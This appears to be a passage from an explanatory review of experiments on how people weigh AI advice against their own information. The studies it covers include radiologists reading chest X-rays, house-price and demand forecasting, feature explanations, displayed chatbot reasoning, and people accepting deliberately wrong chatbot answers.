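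The results are less clear about the clinical history, which the AI lacked. The history reduced the average error by 0.009 without the AI and by about 0.008 with it, so the AI does not seem to have displaced it. But the uncertainty in this comparison is as large as the gain, and the data are also compatible with the AI having eliminated the history's benefit. The value of d cannot show whether the radiologist relied less on the history, because it measures the weight on her whole unaided estimate. She could keep most of that weight while relying less on the history and more on the image.

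### Assigning cases to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then asked how a hospital should assign cases if it could look at the AI's prediction first. For each case it could let the AI decide, ask a radiologist who does not see the prediction, or ask one who does. The best choice minimises

(cost of a missed diagnosis × expected loss from errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

where the loss counts a missed diagnosis as 1 and a false alarm as a fraction of that. The AI costs nothing to run in this calculation, and a radiologist costs $10 per patient whether or not she sees the prediction.

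Few cases were best read by a radiologist using the AI. When the AI rated a finding as very unlikely, its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate without it.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Assigning cases to minimize costly errors would also save about $5 of radiologists' time per patient compared with having them read every case unaided. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a hospital would show them the AI's prediction in many more cases. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would make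 the same decision.

This calculation treats one finding at a time. A radiologist may still need to check an X-ray for other diseases after the AI clears it of one, so the hospital would save less time than the figures suggest. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the hospital sent them only the cases the AI found difficult.

### Objections to the experiment

The specialists' answers are expert opinions, and some of them may be wrong. The AI's measured performance depends heavily on the standard used. When the researchers instead scored each radiologist against the other participants' average reading, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists if those readings used the patient's history and 48% if they didn't.

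Agarwal and colleagues reply that most chest diseases have no definitive test, and that doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Their panel rated every patient, which avoids this selective labels problem. The alternative standards agreed with the panel in at least 88.9% of cases and produced broadly the same pattern, in which confident predictions helped and uncertain ones hurt.

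The average effects were less stable. The AI clearly made radiologists less accurate when the standard was the participants' readings of the X-ray alone, raising their error by 0.019, but it made them slightly more accurate when the standard was the specialists' average probability, not rounded to yes or no. The benefit of the clinical history was statistically significant in only three of six such checks. It was largest when the people who set the standard had seen the history, and it disappeared when they had not. We would expect this if the history helps people find the right answer, but it could also happen if the same notes swayed both groups without making them more accurate.

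Although no patient's treatment depended on the answers, the radiologists seem to have tried about as hard as usual. They disagreed with the panel in about 19% of cases, the same rate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for Stanford. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. The experiment cannot show whether radiologists would learn to combine the evidence better after months of using the same AI.

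The AI's age is a harder objection to answer, because a newer system might make fewer of the uncertain predictions that did the harm, and radiologists might weigh its predictions differently. The August 2026 revision by Agarwal and colleagues keeps the same main conclusions, but it is not a substitute for testing a newer AI. Evidence from breast imaging is mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. However, the 12 breast-screening radiologists studied by Gommers and colleagues improved with a commercial system.

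### Differences between radiologists

Even if the average effect is zero, some radiologists could also benefit while others do worse. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined this with data from 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. Error was measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and unaided radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from increasing error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. After an adjustment for chance variation, the half of the radiologists who did best with the AI improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

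Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools were not reliable predictors, alone or together. Neither was accuracy without the AI, which the researchers measured on one set of patients while measuring the AI's effect on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship in which weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will tend to do better on a second reading, even if the AI has no effect.

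The AI's accuracy predicted its effect much better. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8 points. Radiologists failed to recognise many of the AI's worst mistakes. Overestimates of disease generally reduced accuracy more than underestimates of the same size. Yu and colleagues warn against treating these patterns as evidence of how radiologists think, because the AI's errors are also related to how likely the patient is to be ill.

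Agarwal and colleagues also estimated b and d separately for each radiologist. The individual weights clustered around the overall estimates, so the combination of underweighting and double counting does not seem to come from a few unusual radiologists.

### Guessing ages with an AI

*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the July 2026 experiment on AI recommendations, applied a similar equation to non-experts. Its 377 online participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI prediction based on the same photograph, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

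The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' probability estimates pointed to the correct answer in 61.8% of cases before they saw the AI's advice and 66.2% after, so most would have done better by copying the AI. They gave an estimated weight of 0.51 to the AI's information and 0.78 to their own. Relative to their own judgement, they gave the AI about twice as much weight as the radiologists did, but still too little.

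Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, overall and separately for people over and under 21. They revised their answers in much the same way as the others, which suggests that not knowing the AI's accuracy was not the main reason participants gave it little weight. Participants who were more confident in their first answers gave the AI less weight.

Two results differ from the radiology study. First, the answers could be explained without assuming that participants neglected overlap, since the equation fitted slightly better when it allowed for overlap. Second, the equation fitted poorly. Participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, mostly when the AI agreed with them. They changed it most when the AI contradicted an answer they had been almost sure of. Among those who had put the chance of being over 21 at 10% or less, an "Over 21" recommendation raised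 the average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. For someone starting at 2.5%, the equation with the estimated weights predicts only about 10%.

A simpler rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in participants' average responses, compared with 42% for the equation. Under this rule, participants keep their answer if the AI is on the same side of 50%, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. The estimated move was 56% of the distance, so someone at 2.5% would go to 29% if the AI disagreed. However, the equation described about a third of individual participants better than a more flexible version of the rule did.

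The difference may come partly from the form of the advice. The radiologists saw a probability, which they could weigh as evidence, whereas these participants saw only a verdict to accept or reject. But when the researchers reanalysed the radiology data, they found signs that radiologists also changed their assessments most when a fairly confident AI contradicted their own strong opinion. If so, the weight radiologists give the AI depends on how sharply it disagrees with them, and a single value of b describes them only on average.

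## Information that only the person has

In the radiology experiment, the patient's history was private information because the AI used only the X-ray. Such information is the strongest reason to keep a person in a decision. If a radiologist reads X-rays better than an AI does, developers may close the gap with more training data, but training cannot supply a fact about a patient that the AI's inputs neither contain nor predict.

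As early as 1993, *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends partly on how much contextual information there is and whether it is available to both. But people with extra information often use it badly, partly because of how they combine it with the algorithm's answer.

### Averaging with the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied this problem in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Their model has public features, which both the person and the algorithm can use, and private features, which only the person knows. In a simple form, it is

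outcome = effect of public features + effect of private features + random noise

Suppose a shop manager uses an algorithm to help forecast how many bottles of a drink she will sell next week. The algorithm has data on the price and the season (public features) but not on local events, so a street festival outside the shop is a private feature. If the algorithm estimates the effects of price and season better than she does, her best forecast is the algorithm's figure plus the sales she expects the festival to add.

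Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to use *naive advice weighting* instead. People who do this average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they have useful private information. The table shows what happens if the manager gives each forecast a weight of one half.

| Her situation | Algorithm | Her own forecast | Average | Best answer |
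|---|---|---|---|---|
| No festival | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Festival worth +40 | 100 | 160 | 130 | 140 |
| Festival worth +40, season misjudged | 100 | 90 | 95 | 140 |

In the first row, she has overestimated the effect of the season by 20 and should copy the algorithm, so the average gives the algorithm too little weight. In the second, she has made the same mistake but also knows about the festival, and the average gives the algorithm too much weight.

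No other constant weight is right in both rows. If she always copied the algorithm, she would be right in the first row but 40 too low in the second. If she gave it a weight of one-third, she would be right in the second row but 13 too high in the first.

In the third row, she has underestimated the effect of the season by 50, so her forecast is below the algorithm's even though the festival will raise sales. Any weighted average of 90 and 100 lies between them, so she cannot reach 140 even if she chooses a new weight for each case. She has to separate the festival's effect of 40 from the rest of her forecast and add it to the algorithm's figure.

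The general reason is easy to see in symbols. Let e be her error about the public features, p the effect of the private ones and w the weight she gives the algorithm. Leaving out random noise,

error of the average = (1 − w)e − wp

Putting a higher weight w on the algorithm's forecast removes more of the person's mistake, e, but also more of her private information, p. If e and p are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance, the best constant weight is one half. Averaging the two forecasts then gives half the mean squared error of either one, which may be why averaging seems sensible. But adding p to the algorithm's forecast would leave no error.

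### Three experiments on adjusting an algorithm

In their first online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people access to an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended towards naive advice weighting, following the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

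In the second experiment, people were told which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. A shop manager who knows that the algorithm uses only price and season can tell that its figure leaves out the festival, and that disagreeing with it about the season is no reason to override it.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging at all. They encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information, and error fell by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so comparing them does not show how much better the second method is. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* takes this idea further by asking people only for their adjustment to the algorithm's prediction.

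Knowing what information an algorithm uses is not always enough. The radiologists knew what the AI used but still treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Their task was harder in one respect than that of the shop manager, who can name the festival and estimate its effect separately. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia may not know how much of her suspicion comes from the film and how much from the patient's history.

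### House prices with and without a photograph

An experimenter can measure the effect of private information directly by giving it to some people and not to others. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues did this with house prices in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025). Their AI estimated each price from the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants had the same five facts, and about half also had a photograph of the house. The researchers stressed to participants that the AI had not used the photographs, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues' *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022).

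Participants first estimated the price of each of 15 houses on their own. They then saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty and adjusted it. The table shows the average errors of the 101 people in the analysis.

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People without the photograph did about as well with the AI as the AI did alone. People with the photograph clearly did better than the AI when they had its help, although their estimates without its help were much worse than the AI's. A person with extra information can therefore improve on an algorithm's estimates even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person alone.

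The photograph reduced error by $50,772 when people worked alone, but by only $12,086 when they had the AI. Some of this drop may be harmless, because the AI's estimate can correct some of the same mistakes as the photograph, such as misjudging what a large house's floor area is worth. But people also missed much of the improvement that was possible. Hemmer and colleagues calculated that, with the photograph, always choosing whichever was closer to the true price, the person's original estimate or the AI's, would have reduced the AI's error by $61,970. Participants captured about 45% of that gain, compared with 34% of a smaller possible gain ($42,995) without the photograph. They lost nearly half of what they had captured, mainly because they also moved away from the AI's estimate on houses where it had been closer.

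The photographs seem to have helped people judge when to depart from the AI, as well as giving them information it didn't have. But everyone judged the same 15 houses, so the result could partly depend on how informative those photographs were.

In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues found a larger gain without any private information. They had 144 people classify 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. Each AI got four images wrong, but the researchers had trained the second to do well on images that people find difficult. People misclassified 24.7% of images with the first AI and 14.6% with the second, compared with about 30% alone. As long as differences in skill last, they can therefore matter as much as differences in information.

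### Reminding people what the model lacks

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether reminders help people use information that a model doesn't have. Their 664 participants predicted house prices from eight features, three of which the model lacked: the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating.

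Participants predicted 12 house prices with feedback after each one, then 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminder. Another learned at the start which three features the model lacked. A third learned this at the start and then saw the three features highlighted on every house. The researchers chose the houses so that accounting for the missing features meant raising the model's estimate for half of them and lowering it for the rest, so participants couldn't succeed by always going higher than the model.

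Constant reminders changed how people reached their answers. A regression on the model's price and the three missing features left about half as much variation in their predictions unexplained as it did for people without constant reminders. The change came from participants with a lot of experience browsing homes. Without constant reminders, many of them seem to have ignored the model and judged the house from scratch. One participant who had seen only the first reminder wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because they were missing information. Another, who saw constant reminders, used a much better method, starting from the model's price, assuming it reflected a house with average materials and one or two bathrooms, and adjusting from there.

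Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish when they saw constant reminders. The evidence for this is weaker because it was the only one of eight such changes in this group to reach statistical significance, and it barely did.

Neither kind of reminder clearly improved accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than the model, by an average of $17,466 per house with no reminder, $15,560 with only an initial reminder and $20,226 with constant reminders, but the differences between the groups were not significant overall. Among less experienced participants, the initial reminder alone slightly increased error. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made them trust the model less without helping them correct its estimates, and that constant reminders limited their doubts to the features that were actually missing.

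This seems to conflict with the 25% improvement that Balakrishnan and colleagues found when they told people which features an algorithm used. The groups in the house-price study may have had less to gain from being told. With only eight features and 12 rounds of feedback, people could work out what the model was missing. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the three missing features when they described their method. Child protection call screeners may have hundreds of data fields and no immediate feedback, and in interviews many have been unsure what their model uses.

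The type of heating shows another limit of such reminders. It was one of the best single predictors of price, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for materials and finish. Presumably, features already in the model, such as the year of construction, carried most of the same information. A person who adjusted the price for heating as if it were new information would count the same evidence twice, even though the model had no data on heating. Holstein and colleagues did not find this mistake, but nearly all the houses had the same heating, so participants had little chance to make it.

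An organisation often cannot check for this kind of overlap, because it would need records of a private feature to find out whether the feature adds anything. Often the model doesn't use the feature because no such records exist.

### When a whole group gets the same advice

The cases so far involve one person combining her information with the AI's. Hospitals and companies often also combine several people's judgements, and then it matters whether those people know different things.

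In *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In their experiments, advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

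AI advice can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose five interviewers each judge a job candidate correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time, because three or more of them are seldom wrong together. If they all copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each interviewer improves from 70% to 80%, but the majority vote falls from 84% to 80% because all five votes are now the same.

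People do not copy every recommendation, so the loss will usually be smaller than in this example, and the gain in accuracy from a good enough AI would outweigh it. The loss also matters only if someone combines the judgements. If one doctor decides each case alone, her patients benefit from her greater accuracy even if her colleagues would have said the same.

Groups can avoid the loss by collecting people's judgements before showing them the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 40,000 diagnoses to simulate groups combining people and AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but when the AI failed, people often knew the correct diagnosis. Mixed groups were the most accurate. Fügener and colleagues instead suggest personalising the AI's advice, which worked well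 for both individuals and groups in their tests.

Groups can also fail to use information that only the AI has. In the University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member*, teams that could not verify an AI's contributions discussed them but often rejected them in favour of what most members already preferred, even when the majority was wrong. Facts that only one participant can vouch for seem easy to dismiss, and colleagues who have all seen the AI's answer could dismiss a doctor's private observation in the same way.

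### When overrides help in practice

Outside experiments, people mostly use private information by overriding an algorithm, and business evidence suggests that this can help when a case is unusual. Holstein and colleagues cite a study of business-to-business pricing by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer as evidence that people can beat an algorithm on unique or complex cases even where the algorithm is better overall. Hemmer and colleagues cite 1990s work by Sanders and Ritzman, which found that statistical business forecasts could become more accurate when combined with predictions from people who had contextual information.

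Holstein and colleagues describe field studies in which teachers with an AI system in the classroom compared its messages about students with the students' body language and what the students said they found difficult. As a result, teachers often reinterpreted a recommendation or decided that it did not apply.

The advising programme at Georgia State University has stronger evidence of benefit, although not for overrides alone. Schechtman and colleagues report that the university randomly assigned 1,037 students to the programme or to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had earned six more credits on average, and their grades were 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. The programme also included software alerts and regular reviews of degree plans, so the trial cannot show how much the advisers' private information contributed.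 But of the 11 institutions that tested the programme, only Georgia State found a significant benefit. This suggests that an early-warning system and a set procedure are not enough, and that local conditions, perhaps including the advisers themselves, mattered.

People sometimes override an algorithm to look skilled, so an override doesn't show that they have private information. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who knows whether he forecasts better than an algorithm, and an employer who doesn't. Forecasts would be most accurate if skilled workers used their own judgement and the others copied the algorithm. But if everyone did this, an override would prove skill, and unskilled workers would start overriding too. In the model's equilibrium, unskilled workers therefore override the algorithm at least some of the time, even though they know that doing so makes their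 forecasts worse.

This gives employers a reason to judge overrides by their results rather than by how often they happen. For sales forecasts, that is fairly easy, since a company can record the algorithm's figure and the employee's revision, then see which was closer to actual sales. It could also ask employees to give their reasons when they make revisions, and compare revisions that cite a specific fact, such as a festival, with those that do not. Prices are harder to check, because a company that charges the salesperson's price never learns whether the customer would have accepted the algorithm's.

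### How much stays private as AI processes more

Much of the private information in these studies was private only because of the AI's design. Hemmer and colleagues withheld the photographs from their AI, and the radiology AI could process only images. Current AI systems can process photographs, written notes and recorded conversations. If a hospital or an estate agent gives an AI this material, people will lose part of the advantage that the experiments measured.

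The Georgia State advisers' comments mention students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, none of which were in the university's enrolment data. An AI that processed the comments could take these facts into account. But advisers wrote no comments on most meetings, and the comments exist only because students talked to advisers. If the university replaced the advisers with an AI that used their comments, it would stop getting new comments. In cases like this, a person may still be needed to collect the information even if the AI becomes better at using it. Schechtman and colleagues ask whether people need to collect this information or whether universities should redesign the software.

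Some information is also hard to write down. Holstein and colleagues give the examples of a patient's emotional state and a student's current motivation. They warn that experts asked to spell out such impressions may switch to criteria that are easier to describe but less reliable. A recording might preserve more than a note, if the patient or student agreed. But experts' impressions are not always worth preserving. A doctor may misread a patient from an unfamiliar background, and a reminder to consider the patient's emotional state could then add bias to the decision.

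After each AI upgrade, an organisation can estimate how much private information people still have by checking whether their judgements improve on the new AI's predictions. It should collect those judgements before people see the AI's answer. Fügener and colleagues' results imply that judgements collected afterwards may contain little unique knowledge simply because the advice has made them more alike.

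Upgrades also create a risk for people who have learned to use private information correctly. Suppose the shop's algorithm starts using a calendar of local events. Its forecast for a festival week rises from 100 bottles to 140, which is the best number to order. If nobody tells the manager about the change, she will add 40 for the festival as before and order 180.

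## Explanations, displayed reasoning and chatbot answers

An explanation of the forecast could keep the shop manager from ordering too much. If her screen showed "local events: +40" beside the new figure of 140, she would know that the algorithm had already included the festival. But she would also learn how much local events matter, and might then give them more weight in forecasts she makes alone, or in another shop where festivals don't affect sales. Explanations can therefore change cue weights in ways that the advice alone does not.

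### What a feature explanation shows

A common type of explanation breaks a prediction into a sum:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of cue 1 + contribution of cue 2 + …

Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these contributions separately for each case. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the cues, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among the members of a team.

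Suppose flats cost €9,600 per square metre on average, and an AI predicts €10,050 for one flat. The explanation might show that the district added €650 and the lack of a balcony subtracted €200. An estate agent who raised the estimate above €10,050 because the district is expensive would be counting the district twice.

She could also wrongly conclude that such a district is always worth €650. The figure describes how one AI used the district alongside its other cues. If the AI had taken the same information from the street name, the district's contribution could have been close to zero, even though an agent working alone would still find the district a useful cue.

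### An investment game

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on how explanations affect the weight people give to cues. In the first, 607 online participants played investors. In each round, an investor could keep ten units of money or hand them to a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Investors saw ten of each borrower's characteristics, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

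Participants judged ten borrowers alone, then 20 new ones with an AI, and finally the first ten again without it. In the middle stage, one group saw only the AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. The other group also saw a LIME explanation, with a coloured bar for each characteristic. Participants knew that the AI used the same ten characteristics they saw, so neither had information the other lacked.

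When people saw only the AI's prediction, the weights they placed on the characteristics shrank by an average of 64%, although only three of the changes were statistically significant. These are direct weights, estimated with the prediction held constant, so people may have harmlessly substituted the prediction for the characteristics.

The explanations moved participants' weights on some borrower traits closer to the AI's. In the AI's predictions, competitiveness counted most strongly against a borrower and patience most strongly in favour. The explanations increased participants' weight on competitiveness by 240% and on patience by 95%. They reduced the weight on agreeableness by 45%, a trait that participants had weighted most heavily when deciding alone but that hardly affected the AI's predictions. They also reduced participants' weight on the AI's prediction itself by 27%, although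 both groups expected the AI to be about equally accurate.

The table shows the share of decisions that earned the investor the most money.

| | Alone | With AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made decisions worse, mainly because participants who saw them turned down more of the highly competitive borrowers whom the AI had predicted would repay. They refused to invest in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for participants who saw only the prediction. All of these refusals appear to have been mistakes, because each group's share of correct decisions (53.5% and 78.9%) almost exactly matches the share of cases in which it invested.

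This looks like double counting. The AI's prediction already allowed for the borrower's competitiveness and was still favourable. Participants saw a long bar against the borrower and seem to have marked the borrower down again, even though the explanation showed exactly which evidence their judgement shared with the AI's.

In the final stage, which had no AI, participants who had seen explanations still gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more, but their weight on agreeableness returned to roughly its original level. They had distrusted competitive borrowers from the beginning, so they seem to have kept only the lessons that fitted their beliefs. Participants who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

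### Estate professionals and apartment prices

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 professionals from the German property industry to estimate apartment prices per square metre. The apartments differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green Party. The professionals first used sliders to show how much they thought each attribute raised or lowered the price. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

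Their beliefs about an attribute's effect moved by €299 on average if they had seen explanations, compared with €165 for predictions alone and €166 for no help at all. Seeing the AI's predictions without explanations therefore taught them nothing that the experiment could detect. To measure how far explanations pulled beliefs, the researchers used the formula

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × the AI's figure

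and found that explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the earlier belief to the AI's figure.

Professionals who were confident in a belief gave the AI's figure a weight of about 0.45 when it pointed in the same direction as the belief and 0.15 when it pointed in the opposite direction. When they were unsure, the difference was smaller and not significant.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because someone who followed Bayes' rule would not weigh an explanation by whether it agreed with her. That standard seems too strict, since a person who doesn't know how reliable an AI is has some reason to trust it less when it contradicts something she has good grounds to believe. But even if the behavior is reasonable, it is a practical problem, because explanations will do least to correct the mistakes that experts are most sure about.

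Finally, without any AI, each professional priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had attributed about +€650 to a high share of Green voters and −€610 to a low one. The table shows the average price each group gave for Chemnitz.

| | No help | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
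| Few Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Professionals who had seen explanations estimated a difference of almost €3,000 between the two kinds of district, more than twice the gap the AI had shown them for the western cities. The 153 people were spread over these cells, so each average is based on about 25 people or fewer, and the differences in the bottom row are only borderline significant. The three groups' estimates were about equally accurate. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the professionals applied what they had learned from the AI to a different market, but no evidence that this made them worse at pricing there.

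### Displayed reasoning in a hiring task

The investors and estate professionals had no information that the AI lacked. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people a cue that the AI didn't have and varied how much of the AI's reasoning they saw.

The 752 online participants played hiring managers and judged whether a company should hire each of 40 candidates. A formula determined the right answer from three ratings, weighting education by 1, experience by 1.2 and personality fit by 1.5. Participants first studied ten past decisions to learn what mattered. They saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates, then also saw personality fit for the other 20. Personality fit represented what a manager might learn by meeting someone. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received that rating, and the researchers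 told participants so.

For each candidate, participants made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback. Before the recommendation, one group saw a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw several paragraphs. The text appeared word by word so that people would read it.

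| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, personality hidden from everyone | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, personality shown to the person | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people saw personality | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the private cue well. Those who read extensive reasoning still got 82% of the improvement that people without reasoning got, so "crowds out" in the paper's title is accurate only if it means a partial loss. The result is important because the loss occurred even though participants knew exactly what the AI lacked and had committed to their own answer before they saw its recommendation.

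The last row may overstate even this partial loss. It subtracts accuracy in the first phase from accuracy in the second, so the figure would also be smaller if reasoning had helped people in the first phase. Chen and colleagues report that it did, modestly, because people relied more on an AI that was more accurate than they were. The agreement rates avoid this problem. Once people could see personality fit, reasoning made them agree with the AI about four points more often. That probably made them less accurate, since the researchers designed the task so that people who could see personality fit would outperform the AI.

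The participants also read edited versions of the model's reasoning rather than the raw text. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model rewrite the raw text as three reasons in favour of the decision, in the voice of someone still working it out. They required the brief version to end in a clear decision rather than a phrase such as "difficult to decide". Both versions therefore left out much of the doubt and self-correction that raw reasoning often contains.

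Some doubt would have been justified, because in the paper's sample prompt two of the ten past candidates had identical ratings for education and experience, yet the company hired one and rejected the other. Mentioning this in the text might have reminded participants that personality fit mattered. The experiment is informative about commercial chatbots, which often show tidied summaries too, but it doesn't establish that a full and honest record of the AI's reasoning would have the same effect.

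### Chatbots with hidden errors

People who consult a chatbot usually get an answer and a justification together. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when both are wrong. They used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

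Each puzzle came with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, that participants could consult. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on a random half of the puzzles and the appealing but wrong answer on the rest, with a short rationale each time. The three main experiments had 359, 485 and 450 participants. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments, whether or not they opened the chatbot.

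| | No chatbot | Chatbot would be right | Chatbot would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

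Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. The 80% figure overstates how often that happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants must have made the same mistake alone and then found that the chatbot agreed. Participants gave no first answer, so there is no way to tell these people apart from those who never tried. The safer measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong, or about one additional wrong answer in every seven puzzles.

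Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. A current chatbot would get nearly all such puzzles right, so the average benefit in ordinary use would be larger. The experiment tested how people respond to chatbot errors and did not measure how often they will encounter them.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. In the third, some people got immediate feedback, plus a 20-cent bonus and a lottery entry for each right answer. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without the bonus and feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They were still about 19 percentage points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. Because they received both the bonus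 and the feedback, either could be responsible for the improvement. The feedback also showed them that this chatbot made mistakes.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Unlike the puzzles, which contained everything needed to solve them, a question about a film depends on what someone remembers, and a person who remembers nothing can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because online text seldom mentions such details. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

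In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the other four, which had no money at stake, people without the AI declined between 17% and 44%, and people with it declined between 1% and 3%. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, which made little difference. Pooled across experiments without stakes, the share of all questions that people answered correctly fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

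The fall in correct answers matters most for cue use. Out of every 100 questions, people got wrong about 18 that they would otherwise have got right. They would have guessed some of these correctly, but presumably knew others because they had seen the film. Those people gave up private information, their memory of the turtle, for the AI's answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would restore caution. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When a reminder of these stakes appeared with every question, people with the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and people without it declined 41% instead of 32%. The stakes also led people to consult the AI less often and to answer more questions correctly (16% compared with 11%).

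Under those rules, answering pays only if someone has a better than even chance of being right. People who could consult the AI reported confidence of about 74 with money at stake, so answering made sense by their own estimate. This suggests the main problem was misplaced trust in the AI's answers rather than a general reluctance to admit ignorance.

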